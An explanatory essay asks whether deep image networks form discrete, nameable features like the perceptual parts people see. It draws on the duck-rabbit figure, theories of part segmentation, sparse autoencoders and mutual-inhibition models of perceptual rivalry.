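# Whether deep networks form discrete, nameable features like the parts people see

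## The duck-rabbit and the question it raises about networks

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of an animal's head that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit, but rarely as both at once. It is the best-known ambiguous figure, meaning a fixed image that supports two or more incompatible interpretations. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about it for more than a century because what viewers see changes while the lines stay the same. The drawing is also relevant to deep neural networks, the computer programs that learn from examples to recognise images. If people see by putting together distinct parts such as beaks and ears, networks that learn the same task may contain distinct parts too, and researchers might be able to find and name them.

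In the usual version, two long, slightly parted shapes stick out to the left from a rounded head with one eye and a small dent on its right side. A viewer who takes the long shapes for a bill sees a duck facing left, and the dent is an unevenness at the back of its head. If the viewer takes them for ears instead, the drawing shows a rabbit facing right, and the dent is its mouth.

The German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter* printed the earliest known version of the duck-rabbit, unsigned, on 23 October 1892. According to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, *Harper's Weekly* ran its own version that November, and the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his drawing on it. Jastrow used his version in "The Mind's Eye", an 1899 magazine article quoted in Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein’s duck-rabbit.2* (2021). In the article, he argued that the eye only gathers information and that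 a mind behind the eye orders it.

In *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, Wiseman and Watt (2025) showed the drawing to 300 people and asked what they had seen first. Of these, 213 said the duck, 85 said the rabbit, and two said neither. Context also affects what people see. In an earlier Swiss study that Wiseman and Watt describe, people tended to see a rabbit around Easter and a duck in October. This fits Jastrow's thesis, since the drawing was the same both times.

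### Seeing and seeing-as

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made the figure famous with a simplified drawing in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He began by distinguishing two uses of the word "see". In one, a person says what is in front of them and can back it up with a description or a copy. In the other, a person sees a likeness between two faces, which somebody else might miss even while drawing both faces accurately.

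Someone who has only ever seen the rabbit will say "It's a rabbit" and would have no reason to say "Now I'm seeing it as a rabbit". A bystander who knows about the duck can say that this person is seeing it as a rabbit. Wittgenstein called this steady condition the "continuous seeing" of an aspect, where an aspect is one way of seeing the figure. He distinguished it from the "dawning" of an aspect ("lighting up" in a later translation), which happens when the rabbit suddenly gives way to a duck. The viewer then has a new perception but also knows that the drawing has not changed. An exact copy of what the viewer sees would be the same before and after.

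Philosophers disagree about how much of ordinary vision counts as seeing-as. Child, in *Wittgenstein, Seeing-As, and Novelty*, thinks Wittgenstein was willing to apply the term to someone who never notices the duck, but adds that a switch also involves an experience of change. Child cites evidence that people can have one ability without the other. At a certain age, children see a duck when the figure is among ducks and a rabbit when it is among rabbits, but they cannot see it flip. Baz, in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, takes the narrower view that aspects can only dawn. For Baz, an aspect contrasts with what is objectively there to see, such as a red circle or a knife and fork, and it is a mistake to treat all seeing as seeing-as.

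A network that outputs "duck" is like a person who has never noticed the rabbit, and on Baz's view that person isn't seeing-as. An ordinary image-recognition network also computes the same numbers each time it processes the same image, so nothing in it corresponds to the figure flipping while a viewer looks at it. It is safer to compare what we find in a network with a percept, in the plain sense of a viewer's interpretation of an image at a given moment.

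Wittgenstein would probably have been unimpressed by any discovery about mechanism. He imagined a physiological explanation in which the eyes scan the figure along a different path for each aspect. He wrote that such an explanation introduces a new criterion for seeing, and that this "can screen the old problem from view, but not solve it". Similarly, finding a duck detector inside a network would help explain why the network outputs "duck", but would leave open whether the network sees anything *as* a duck. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026), one of the few attempts to apply the distinction to a network, explicitly makes no claim that the model has such experiences.

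### From the drawing to the network

The tempting inference goes like this:

1. A person looking at the duck-rabbit sees one reading at a time.
2. So the two readings are distinct units inside the viewer, and each inhibits the other.
3. A network that learns from similar images will form similar units.
4. So the network's features, the properties of an image that it represents, should be discrete and nameable, as parts are.

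It is widely accepted that a viewer cannot see the drawing as a duck and a rabbit at the same time. Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* that the drawing falls under both concepts, but the impression is not of both animals simultaneously. This limit seems to apply only to a single figure, though. Many people at first cannot see two side-by-side copies as different animals even when they try, but Mathewson (2018), in *Duck Eats Rabbit*, found that the phrase "duck eats rabbit" helps them do it. So a viewer can see both animals at once if they are in different places. If a duck unit inhibits a rabbit unit, it presumably does so only within the same patch of the visual field.

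Step 2 is a much bigger jump. Exclusivity, the tendency to see or report only one interpretation at a time, describes the end of the process. The visual system might work out both readings in full and settle on one late, or it might never get far with the other. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on how percepts alternate in people and from the models of rivalry that scientists fit to the results.

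Step 2 also slides from whole animals to parts. In *Towards a Multi-level Exploration of Human and Computational Re-representation*, Olteţeanu, Schöttner and Bahety (2019) divide the drawing into six groups of lines and textures. One group serves as beak or ears, another as feathers or fur, and another as the back of the duck's head or the rabbit's mouth. On this analysis, a viewer who switches animals can keep the same groups and change only what each one is taken to be. In a different figure, which shows either a girl's face or a saxophonist, the viewer has to regroup the marks, because those that make up the saxophone cut across the girl's nose and chin. Olteţeanu and colleagues leave open whether the parts determine the whole, the whole determines the parts, or one part is decisive. So even if "duck" and "rabbit" compete, it doesn't follow that the pieces of the drawing compete, or that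 a piece has a name before the viewer has settled on an animal. Research on how people divide objects into parts bears on this, and on the phrase "as parts are" in step 4.

The natural support for step 3 is the universality conjecture, which holds that analogous features form across different models and tasks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In*. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, in four image networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Universality would also show only that networks resemble each other, while the inference needs them to resemble people. Comparing network features directly with the parts that people pick out is a better test.

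To find out whether the conclusion in step 4 is true, researchers have to study the features themselves. The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails, since networks might form discrete, nameable features for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

### What is inside a network

A network is made of layers of units. Each unit is an artificial neuron that outputs a single number, its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies the activations of units in the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results. Many networks then replace a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights. A unit excites a unit in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

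Suppose a unit receives input from two others, with weights +1 and −1. If their activations are 3 and 2, the unit's activation is 3 − 2 = 1. If the second input rises to 5, the total is −2 and the activation drops to zero. The second input inhibits the unit, meaning that it lowers the unit's activation. Inhibition is mutual when two units each lower the other's activation. In a network whose signals only run forwards, two units in the same layer cannot inhibit each other directly, so rivalry between them has to run through cross-connections from one layer to the next.

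Much of the work on visual features studies convolutional networks. Each unit in such a network depends on a small window of the previous layer, and the network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Olah and colleagues studied a convolutional network called InceptionV1 and could interpret some of these weights directly. For example, the weights into a curve detector are positive along the path of the curve where earlier detectors respond to similar orientations, and negative where they respond to opposing ones.

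A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches. The image encoder in Agate's experiments cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares and turns each square into a list of 1,024 numbers. At each layer, the network updates every patch's list with information from the other patches, in proportions it computes separately for each image, and then passes the list through ordinary units. Inhibition is harder to identify than in a convolutional network because the stored weights alone do not determine how strongly one patch will affect another.

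Vision-language models take both images and text. In generative ones, an image encoder (often a vision transformer) passes its patch lists to a language model, which then writes a caption or an answer. Such a model could represent both animals in the encoder and still write only "duck", which is one reason to examine its internal representations separately from its output.

Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which here means a function that takes an image and returns one number. This definition is broad enough to include both average brightness and the amount of duck bill in the picture. In practice, researchers look for features among directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of the units in a layer. For example, a feature might be 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single unit is the special case in which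 one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Directions matter because single units often respond to more than one feature. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such cases to superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions. If they are right, inspecting units one at a time will miss many of the features, and another method is needed to recover the directions.

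### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common method is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write *a* for the list of activations in a layer. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … dₘ, usually many more than the layer has units, and approximates each *a* as

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with every z zero or positive and nearly all of them zero.

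The list of z values is the code. In matrix form this is a ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions. (Many versions also add a constant list.) During training, the autoencoder computes a code from *a*, rebuilds *a* from the code, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error between the original and rebuilt *a*. To keep the code sparse, some versions add a penalty on large codes, while the TopK version keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.

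Here is a toy case, a layer with three units and a dictionary with four directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 1)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 1)
- d₃ = (1, 1, 0)
- d₄ = (0, 0, 1)

Say the activations are (2, 1, 3). The code (2, 1, 0, 0) rebuilds them exactly, because 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). The code (1, 0, 1, 2), which uses three directions, also rebuilds them exactly. With more directions than units, many codes can rebuild the same activations, and the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. With K = 2, only (2, 1, 0, 0) gives an exact match. If d₁ responds to bills and d₂ to feathers, a researcher would conclude that the image contains a lot of bill and some feather, even though no single unit stands for either.

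Real dictionaries are far larger. Agate used 65,536 directions, with at most 32 active for any patch, and the rebuilt activations captured 93% of the variance in the originals. An autoencoder produces a list of separate directions whatever it is applied to, so the list alone can't prove that the network's own features are separate, and researchers still disagree about whether they are.

### Four questions that people run together

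"Does the network have a beak feature?" combines at least four questions: whether the features are discrete, whether people can name them, whether they match the parts that people see, and whether rival features compete. The examples in Olah and colleagues show that the answers can differ.

Curve detectors are easy to name, but it is less clear that they are discrete. They come in families that together cover every orientation, and as a picture of a curve rotates, one detector's activation gradually falls while its neighbour's rises. The units are separate, but the orientation they represent varies continuously. The cat-and-car unit is as separate as any other unit in the network, but no single name fits it.

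A feature that has a name may not match a part that people see, either. Detectors for fur texture and for a dog's body will be active on many of the same photographs, so someone who looks only at those photographs could give both the same label, even though only the body detector would correspond to a part of the animal. The detectors for fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other can be described exactly and seem to help find the edges of objects, but no one would call the pattern they detect a part of an object.

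Whether features compete is also a separate question from whether they represent parts. Wheels and windows are clearly parts, but their detectors in InceptionV1 cooperate by exciting the same car detector. The network's clearest example of competition is between the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other although the heads differ in pose and not in their parts. For the duck-rabbit, Agate found features for both animals active together in the image encoder on all 12 versions tested. This doesn't rule out inhibition, because each set of features might have been more active without the other. To test for inhibition, researchers have to change one set and measure the effect on the other.

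## What a perceptual part is for a human viewer

A perceptual part is a piece of an object that the human visual system treats as a unit, whether or not it has a name. To compare a network's features with parts, we need to know which pieces count, and psychologists identify them in different ways. Some look for the places where people divide a shape. Others propose that people build up objects from a stock of simple volumes, and a third group relies on the pieces people mention when they describe something. These approaches usually give the same answer for the handle of a cup, but they give different answers in cases that matter for the duck-rabbit.

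### Where people divide a shape

Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*, started from the geometric fact that when two solid shapes push into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease, like the one where a candle enters a birthday cake. An inward crease is therefore good evidence that one piece ends and another begins, even if the pieces were never separate. A nose, for example, meets the face in this kind of crease.

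Since many objects are smooth, Hoffman and Richards extended the idea from sharp creases to curvature, which measures how tightly a line bends at each point. They count curvature as positive where an outline bulges out of the object and negative where it dips in. Their minima rule divides an outline at each negative minimum of curvature, the point in a dip where the line bends most tightly. The version for solid surfaces applies the same idea to the directions in which the surface curves most and least.

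The wave y = cos x shows how the rule works. If the object is the region below the line, the curvature is

κ(x) = cos x / (1 + sin² x)^(3/2)

The curvature equals +1 at the crests (x = 0, 2π and so on) and −1 at the bottoms of the troughs (x = π, 3π and so on). The cuts go at the troughs, so each part is a hill. All the parts change if the object is instead the region above the same line. Every curvature changes sign, the cuts move to the crests, and each part is a lobe that hangs down between two neighboring crests.

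People's judgments of similarity seem to follow the rule. Hoffman and Richards briefly showed people a half-moon and asked which of two others looked more like it. One had the same contour with the object on the other side of the line. The other had a mirror-reversed contour with two of its parts swapped, and nearly everyone chose it. Other evidence suggests that concavities have a special status. *Part-based representations of visual shape* (Singh and Hoffman, 2001) cites a finding that a shape with a concave corner pops out from a crowd of shapes with convex corners, but a shape with a convex corner does not pop out from a crowd with concave ones.

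The rule is incomplete because it marks points on an outline without joining them into cuts. An L-shaped block has one inward crease, at its inside corner, and a cut starting there could plausibly continue in three ways. Hoffman and Richards were happy with this result, since people also find the block ambiguous. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman later added a short-cut rule: other things being equal, people prefer the shortest possible cuts. They reported five experiments in support of it.

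Parts also depend on scale. At one scale a nose is a part of a face, and at a finer scale a wart is a part of the nose. Boundaries vary in strength, with a tight dip making a stronger boundary than a shallow one. So even on this geometrical account, an object doesn't have a fixed number of parts.

### Building objects from simple volumes

The minima rule locates parts but does not describe their shapes. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposes that viewers also divide objects mainly at concavities, but then match each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, called geons, such as a brick, a cylinder or a cone. In this theory, a viewer recognises an object from a few geons and the relations between them. The relations matter because the same curved handle makes a cylinder a cup when attached to its side and a pail when attached across its top.

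The number 36 comes from thinking of each geon as a cross-section that moves along an axis:

- The edges of the cross-section are straight or curved (2 options).
- The cross-section has one of three degrees of symmetry (3).
- Its size stays constant, expands, or expands and then contracts (3).
- The axis is straight or curved (2).

These contrasts give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. Biederman chose them because they look the same from almost any angle. A straight line in an image nearly always comes from a straight edge in the world, but the edge's apparent length depends on where the viewer stands. People are also slow and inaccurate at judging exact lengths and degrees of curvature.

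Of the main accounts, this one makes parts the most discrete. Biederman compares geons to phonemes, the few dozen sounds that make up all of a language's words. He estimates 57.6 ways to relate two geons. (The number isn't whole because one of the relations, being above, below or beside, applies to only about 80% of objects.) That allows 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600, objects with two geons, and about 154 million with three. He generously estimates that people can readily tell apart about 30,000 objects, so two or three geons should usually be enough to identify an object.

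Biederman and colleagues showed people line drawings for a tenth of a second and asked them to name the objects. Some of the objects needed six or nine components to look complete. With only three or four of these present, people still named almost 90% of these objects correctly.

In another experiment, the researchers erased parts of the lines in drawings of objects. When the gaps fell in the middle of a line, where viewers could fill them in, people named most of the objects given enough time. When the gaps fell at the concavities, and the remaining lines seemed to join up across the boundary between two parts, the median error rate was 100%. For most of these drawings, even five seconds of viewing didn't help. To test whether the missing corners caused the errors, the researchers also erased corners without creating false joins. People who saw these drawings for three quarters of a second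 made errors on fewer than 10% of them.

This is good evidence that people need to recover something like parts to recognise a drawing, but much weaker evidence for geons specifically. Biederman acknowledges that none of the experiments tested the particular set of 36, or even whether the set is limited. Hoffman and Richards had already objected to fixed volumes in general. They argued that cylinders suit the limbs of animals but not faces, cars or shoes, and that a list long enough to cover everything would explain very little.

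Biederman's later work in *Psychophysical Analyses of Perceptual Representations* used priming, in which seeing one picture makes a later one easier to recognise. The results suggested that people represent objects as part-like volumes rather than as edges or a single model of the whole object. The main rival theory is that people store whole views of an object as templates, and Biederman (2001) was still defending geons against it more than a decade later. Hoffman and Singh (1997) probably summarised the field fairly when they wrote that there were few firm conclusions about how people represent shape, but a growing consensus that parts may help with recognition.

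### The parts people name

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, studied parts through language. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues had given people 90 seconds to list the attributes of objects such as saws, guitars and chairs, and Tversky and Hemenway sorted these attributes into parts and non-parts. To count as a part, an attribute had to name a segment smaller than the whole and fit a sentence like "a saw has a blade", and most untrained judges had to agree that it was a part. "Handle" and "teeth" counted as parts of a saw, while "sharp" and "cuts" did not.

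Parts made up 64% of the attributes for everyday categories such as "chair", but only 20% for broad ones such as "furniture". Tversky and Hemenway noticed that the name of a part often describes both an appearance and a function. A seat, for example, is a squarish, horizontal surface and also the thing one sits on. When 15 people rated how good each part was, the seat scored highest for a chair and the blade for a saw. Agreement between raters ranged from a correlation of 0.21 for a truck to 0.66 for a saw.

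These lists show that people find parts worth mentioning, but not that they use parts to recognise objects. Murphy (1991) argued that everyday categories might be special because they are informative and distinctive in general, and that parts merely tend to accompany these qualities.

Named parts and perceptual parts overlap. In the profile of a face, the minima rule picks out the forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin, and Hoffman and Richards thought it was probably no accident that such pieces are easy to name. But the two don't always match. People list the core of an apple and the pit of a peach as parts, though neither is visible from outside. They also list "wood" for a guitar, which Tversky and Hemenway counted as a part because their judges did. Conversely, Biederman showed people a made-up object they could not have seen before, and they largely agreed about where to divide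 it. They called the pieces "a block" or "a funnel", but these words describe shapes, and nobody had a word for each piece's role in the object.

One name can also cover several different parts. A bird and a cat both have "legs", but Murphy illustrates how different these are by asking us to imagine a bird with a cat's legs. One perceptual part can also have two names, as with the long shapes in the duck-rabbit, which can be seen as a bill or as ears. So a network feature might respond to the same parts that people see without matching any single word, or it might match a word like "leg" while covering parts that look quite different.

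### Hinton's cube

The minima rule can't divide a cube, because a cube has no concavities. People still group its edges, and Hinton (1979), in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, devised a task that shows this. Participants imagine a wire cube on a table, squarely in front of them, with a diagonal running from the bottom, front, left-hand corner to the top, back, right-hand one. They then imagine tipping the cube until it balances on one corner and the diagonal is vertical. They mark the top corner with one fingertip and point to the remaining corners with the other hand.

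Hinton tried this task on more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, and only one got it right. Most pointed to four corners, often in a horizontal square halfway up. They should have pointed to six, because two of the cube's eight corners are the ends of the diagonal.

If each corner of the cube has three coordinates, each 0 or 1, and the vertical diagonal runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), then a corner's height as a fraction of the diagonal is (x + y + z)/3. The three corners with a single 1 are a third of the way up, and the three with two 1s are two thirds of the way up. Each edge joins corners that differ in one coordinate, so the edges between these six corners go alternately up and down and form a zigzag ring.

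The people who pointed to four corners presumably knew that a cube has eight. Hinton's explanation is that people describe an object relative to its own top-to-bottom direction and divide it into parts accordingly. People typically see an upright cube as four edges around the top, four around the bottom and four uprights between them, and every horizontal slice is a square. When the cube stands on a corner, it divides naturally into a tripod of three edges at the top, an upside-down tripod at the bottom and a ring of six edges in the middle. People who have only the first description tend to assume, wrongly, that the horizontal slices are still square.

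Both parsing and the cube's complexity seem to make the task difficult, since people did better, though still not well, when they had to rotate a structure of just three edges in the same way. Hinton ran the tasks as informal demonstrations.

But some of his other observations are hard to explain without parsing. If somebody paints the ring one colour and the other edges another, viewers who see two tripods and a ring find the colours orderly and easy to remember, while viewers who see the same object, in the same position, as an ordinary cube find them jumbled and remember them poorly. A few people also managed the original task by imagining the cube as two horizontal diamonds, one above the other, and tipping the whole thing backwards. They could then point to roughly the right places, but they still couldn't tell that the six corners formed a ring, because in their minds the corners belonged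 to two separate diamonds.

The same twelve edges can therefore have different parts, depending on how a person organises them, and the choice affects which facts about the object are obvious. Even people who know the tripod description often think that the edges at the top are steeper than those in the ring, although each edge climbs exactly a third of the height. People looking at a real wire cube can easily see that there are more than four other corners and that they aren't level. Switching to a different organisation is much harder in imagination, except in simple or familiar cases such as turning an N on its side to get a Z.

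### What changes when an ambiguous figure switches

When a cube comes to look like two tripods and a ring, it has new parts but is still the same object. In the duck-rabbit, by contrast, viewers see a different animal but divide the drawing in the same places. Hoffman and Richards explain this with the minima rule. The animal is on the same side of the outline in both readings, so no curvature changes sign and none of the cuts move. The part seen as a rabbit's ear becomes the upper half of a duck's bill. Hoffman and Richards checked this only by looking at the drawing, but it agrees with the analysis by Olteţeanu and colleagues, in which the groups of lines can stay the same while their identities change.

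Viewers see the vase-faces figure as either a vase or two profiles facing each other, and the contour belongs to whichever they see. Wherever the contour dips into a face, it bulges out of the vase, so all the cuts between parts move when the reading changes, as they do in the cosine wave. Viewers divide the faces into foreheads, noses, lips and chins, but they divide the vase into a base, pieces of stem, a bowl and a rim.

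The Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire cube whose front and back faces seem to swap places. Both readings are of a cube, so neither has concavities, and the edges and corners stay the same except for their depth. The Schröder staircase, a drawing of steps that can also appear upside down, changes more when it reverses in depth. Inward creases become outward ones, and two dots that appeared on the same step now appear on neighbouring steps.

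Another well-known drawing shows either a young woman looking away or an old woman in profile. The young woman's ear becomes the old woman's eye, and her necklace becomes the mouth. These parts change labels, as in the duck-rabbit. But the young woman's cheek and jaw become a single large nose, so the viewer also has to regroup the marks.

| Figure | Side of the outline that is the object | Part boundaries | What changes |
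|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | Same | Same | Labels (bill or ears, back of head or mouth) |
| Vase-faces | Switches | Move, because concavities become convexities | The parts themselves, and so their labels |
| Necker cube | Same | None in either reading | Depth (which face is in front) |
| Young/old woman | Mostly the same | Many stay, but the pieces group differently | Labels and grouping |

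The duck-rabbit tests how a viewer labels parts more than how the viewer segments the drawing. If a network's bill feature and ear feature both responded to the long shapes on the left, this would show that the network has two labels for one region, but not whether it divides the drawing where people do. The vase-faces figure would be a better test of segmentation, because its two readings require dividing the drawing in different places.

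### Textures, faces and the limits of parts

Proposals about human perception differ on whether parts are discrete and have names, though people who compare human parts with network features usually assume both. Geons fit that description best but are the least well supported proposal. The minima rule gives boundaries of varying strength, and the pieces between them may not have names. Hinton proposed that a person represents an object as a definite hierarchy of parts but attaches continuous quantities, such as angles and lengths, to each part. This would explain why people can imagine a penknife gradually closing without losing track of which piece is the blade. I think Hinton's proposal is the most plausible, and it implies that we shouldn't expect every feature that helps describe a part to be all-or-nothing.

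Some of what people see has no perceptual parts. Biederman limited his theory to objects with definite boundaries and suggested that people recognise water, sand and snow by texture and colour. He treated the bristles of a hairbrush the same way, because people don't pick out each bristle before recognising the brush. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, describe a similar division between "stuff", which people represent by summary statistics, and "things", which they pick out individually. They add that the visual system's first grouping of an image is tentative and may change when the eyes move. The duck-rabbit's feathers or fur can be named but are closer to stuff than to things.

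Faces are a more serious problem for part-based theories. Kreiman (2018), in *Psychophysical studies of visual object recognition*, describes three effects that researchers take as evidence that people process faces as wholes:

- **Inversion:** people find it hard to notice local changes in a face when it is upside down.
- **Composite faces:** the top half of one face joined to the bottom half of another looks like a new person, different from both of the originals.
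- **Parts and wholes:** changing one local feature alters how the entire face looks.

Configural processing is psychologists' term for sensitivity to how parts are arranged, as well as to which parts are present. Part-based theories can account for much of it. The cup and the pail have the same geons and differ only in arrangement, and Hinton's descriptions include the position of each part relative to the whole. The effect of inversion isn't too surprising on Hinton's view either, because a viewer who takes the wrong end of a face as its top will describe its features in unfamiliar terms. The composite effect is harder to explain. The top half of the face hasn't changed, so if people represented it independently of the bottom half, it should still look like the same person's eyes and forehead.

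Biederman replies that faces may be a special case. He suggests that people have evolved mechanisms for detecting the small quantitative differences that signal age, emotion or threat, and warns against generalising from faces to other objects. He also suspects that people can tell that something is a face faster than they can tell whose face it is, and his theory covers only the first. This is a reasonable way to limit the theory, but Biederman offers it as a conjecture, and it implies that parts and their names don't fully describe how people see faces, which are among the most important things they look at.

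The duck-rabbit is an awkward case for this reply. Deciding whether it is a duck or a rabbit means choosing between kinds of animal, which Biederman's theory is meant to cover. But the drawing also shows a head with an eye and, in one reading, a mouth. If people process it even partly as a face, whether the long shapes look like a bill or ears may depend on the whole head, and a viewer might not be able to label any part on its own.

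## Whether rival percepts inhibit each other in people

However people label the long shapes in the duck-rabbit, they usually see one animal at a time, and if they keep looking, they tend to switch to the other. The standard explanation is that the groups of brain cells behind the two percepts inhibit each other. A fair amount of evidence supports this, but most of it comes from binocular rivalry, in which researchers show each eye a different image. A viewer shown a face in one eye and a house in the other usually sees the face for some seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend.

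### What viewers report

Switches between rival percepts come at irregular times. Koralus (2014), in *Can visual cognitive neuroscience learn anything from the philosophy of language?*, cites evidence that how long one percept of the Necker cube lasts does not predict how long the next will last. The durations roughly follow a gamma distribution, in which most percepts last a moderate time and a few last much longer. Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Multistability and Perceptual Inference*, describe the same pattern in binocular rivalry.

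According to studies that Koralus cites, people can deliberately speed up or slow down their switching between percepts most easily with the duck-rabbit, less easily with the Necker cube, and least easily in binocular rivalry. So the three may not share a single mechanism. But people who switch quickly in binocular rivalry also tend to switch quickly when they watch two sets of moving stripes that seem either to slide over each other or to move together. *Does Cortical Inhibition Explain the Correlation Between Bistable Perception Paradigms?* treats this correlation as a sign of some common cause.

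Rival percepts also exclude each other less completely than most accounts assume. *Seeing Double* reports an online survey in which 282 people, mostly psychology students in Germany, viewed six ambiguous figures. In about 40% of the answers, people said both readings were visible, or easier to see, at the same time. Such answers were less common for figures like the duck-rabbit, where the whole object has to be reinterpreted.

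The researchers then scanned the brains of 17 people who had often given this answer while showing them pictures of landscapes that also form faces. On average, these people reported seeing both for 12.3 seconds at a time, compared with 9.4 for the landscape alone and 8.7 for the face alone, though the differences were not statistically reliable. A brain region that responds to places was less active when they reported both than when they reported only the landscape. Two face regions gave no clear result, because their activity didn't differ even between "face" and "landscape" reports.

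This is only weak evidence against exclusivity in the duck-rabbit. The researchers chose people who already said they could see both, and asked them to divide their time evenly between the three percepts. A mountain can also be both part of a landscape and the nose of a larger face without much conflict, whereas a bill can't easily be seen as a pair of ears at the same time.

Young children rarely see ambiguous figures reverse. Doherty and Wimmer, in *Children's understanding of ambiguous figures*, showed 65 children both readings of a figure, then asked them to watch it for a minute and report any change. They also gave the children a task in which the experimenter named one reading and the child had to name the other.

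| Mean age | Saw the figure reverse | Passed the naming task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years 10 months | 19% | 43% |
| 4 years 8 months | 26% | 78% |
| 5 years 4 months | 57% | 86% |

Children can therefore name both readings about a year before most of them experience a reversal. In an earlier study that Doherty and Wimmer describe, no child reported a reversal without first being told about the second reading. Doherty and Wimmer suggest that children must first understand that one picture can stand for two things. They then probably need mental imagery and enough self-control to set aside what they currently see. Psychologists also call this self-control "inhibition", but it is a skill of the whole person, not an effect of one group of cells on another.

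### Two units that inhibit each other

The simplest model of rivalry has two units, one for each percept, and each unit stands for a large group of neurons. Both receive the same input *I* from the image. Each unit's activity is this input minus β times the rival's activity and minus φ times the unit's own adaptation, and a negative total counts as zero. Adaptation is a kind of fatigue, which builds up slowly while a unit is active and fades slowly when it is quiet. Writing *u* for activity and *a* for adaptation, we have

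u₁ = max(0, I − βu₂ − φa₁)

u₂ = max(0, I − βu₁ − φa₂)

Each *a* drifts towards its own unit's *u* over seconds. *Canonical Cortical Circuit Model Explains Rivalry, Intermittent Rivalry, and Rivalry Memory* (Vattikuti, Thangaraj and colleagues, 2016) uses a more elaborate version of these equations.

Suppose I = 1, β = 2 and there is no adaptation. If unit 1 has an activity of 1, unit 2's input is 1 − 2 = −1, so its activity stays at 0. Unit 1 then receives no inhibition and stays at 1. The units could also balance at ⅓ each, but that balance is unstable. If unit 1 rises slightly, it pushes unit 2 down by twice as much, which lets unit 1 rise further. Without adaptation, one unit therefore stays active and keeps the other at 0.

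Adaptation gradually weakens the winner. Its activity, u₁, equals I − φa₁ and settles at I/(1 + φ) as a₁ catches up with u₁. Once the loser's own adaptation has faded, its input is I − βu₁, which becomes positive when u₁ falls below I/β = 0.5. Without noise, the percept therefore switches only if I/(1 + φ) < I/β, or equivalently φ > β − 1 = 1.

- With φ = 0.5, the winner settles at 1/1.5 = 0.67. It never gets down to 0.5, and the percept is stuck.
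- With φ = 1.5, the winner heads for 1/2.5 = 0.4. When it passes 0.5, the loser comes on and starts to inhibit it, the winner drops further, and the two quickly change places. The new winner then tires while the old one recovers.

Without noise, this model switches at regular intervals, so modellers add random fluctuations to get the irregular timing that people report. Noise can also cause a switch when the model is stuck on one percept. When the winner is at 0.67, the loser's total is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33, and a random fluctuation of more than 0.33 will turn it on.

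When an ambiguous stimulus disappears for a while and then returns, people often see the same percept as before. The model seemed to predict the opposite, because the previously dominant unit is fatigued and its rival has recovered. Vattikuti and colleagues resolved this by giving both units a little background activity, so that the dominant unit keeps inhibiting its rival during the gap.

They compared the model with data from an illusion in which two pairs of dots take turns at opposite corners of a square, and the dots seem to move either up and down or from side to side. In the sixteen people who watched it, percepts lasted for slightly more frames when the interval between frames was longer, and early percepts lasted longer than later ones. The revised model reproduced both effects.

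The children's results are harder to explain. If duck cells and rabbit cells compete whenever the drawing is in view, a four-year-old who knows both animals should see it flip. Perhaps the second group of cells competes only weakly until the viewer has learned to see that animal in the drawing. The model could accommodate this by giving one unit a weaker input, but it doesn't explain why the input would depend on what the child understands.

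### A network for the Necker cube

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues applied mutual inhibition to a drawing of a Necker cube. The colleagues included Hinton, who devised the task with the tipped cube. Their network has 16 units, two for each of the drawing's eight corners. For the lower left corner, one unit stands for "front, lower left" and the other for "back, lower left". The units form two groups of eight, one for each way of seeing the cube.

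Each unit has excitatory connections with its three neighbours in the same group, the corners at the other ends of its edges, and inhibitory connections with two units in the other group. One of these two gives a different label to the same corner of the drawing. The other gives the same label to a different corner, though a cube can have only one corner at, say, the front, lower left. Rumelhart and colleagues set the strengths so that two inhibitory inputs cancel three excitatory ones. If each excitatory weight is 1, each inhibitory weight is −1.5. The drawing also gives every unit a small positive input.

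The simulation starts with all the units off and updates them one at a time in random order. Each update moves a unit's activation towards 1 if its total input is positive and towards 0 otherwise. A unit with three active neighbours and two active competitors gets 3 − 3 = 0 plus the small input from the drawing, so it turns on. With only two active neighbours, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and turns off. A group that gains an early lead therefore tends to activate its remaining units and switch off the other group. The 16 units have 65,536 possible on-off patterns, but with a weak input from the drawing, the network almost always ends with one group fully on and the other fully off.

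When the input from the drawing is strong, the network occasionally settles on an impossible cube with two front faces, using four units from each group. Each active unit has two active neighbours and one active competitor, so it receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 plus the input from the drawing, which is enough to keep it on. But the impossible cube satisfies the constraints much less well. The weights between active pairs add up to 12 for an ordinary cube, one for each edge, and only 8 − 6 = 2 for the impossible one. When all the units are off at the start, the network nearly always moves towards one of the two ordinary cubes.

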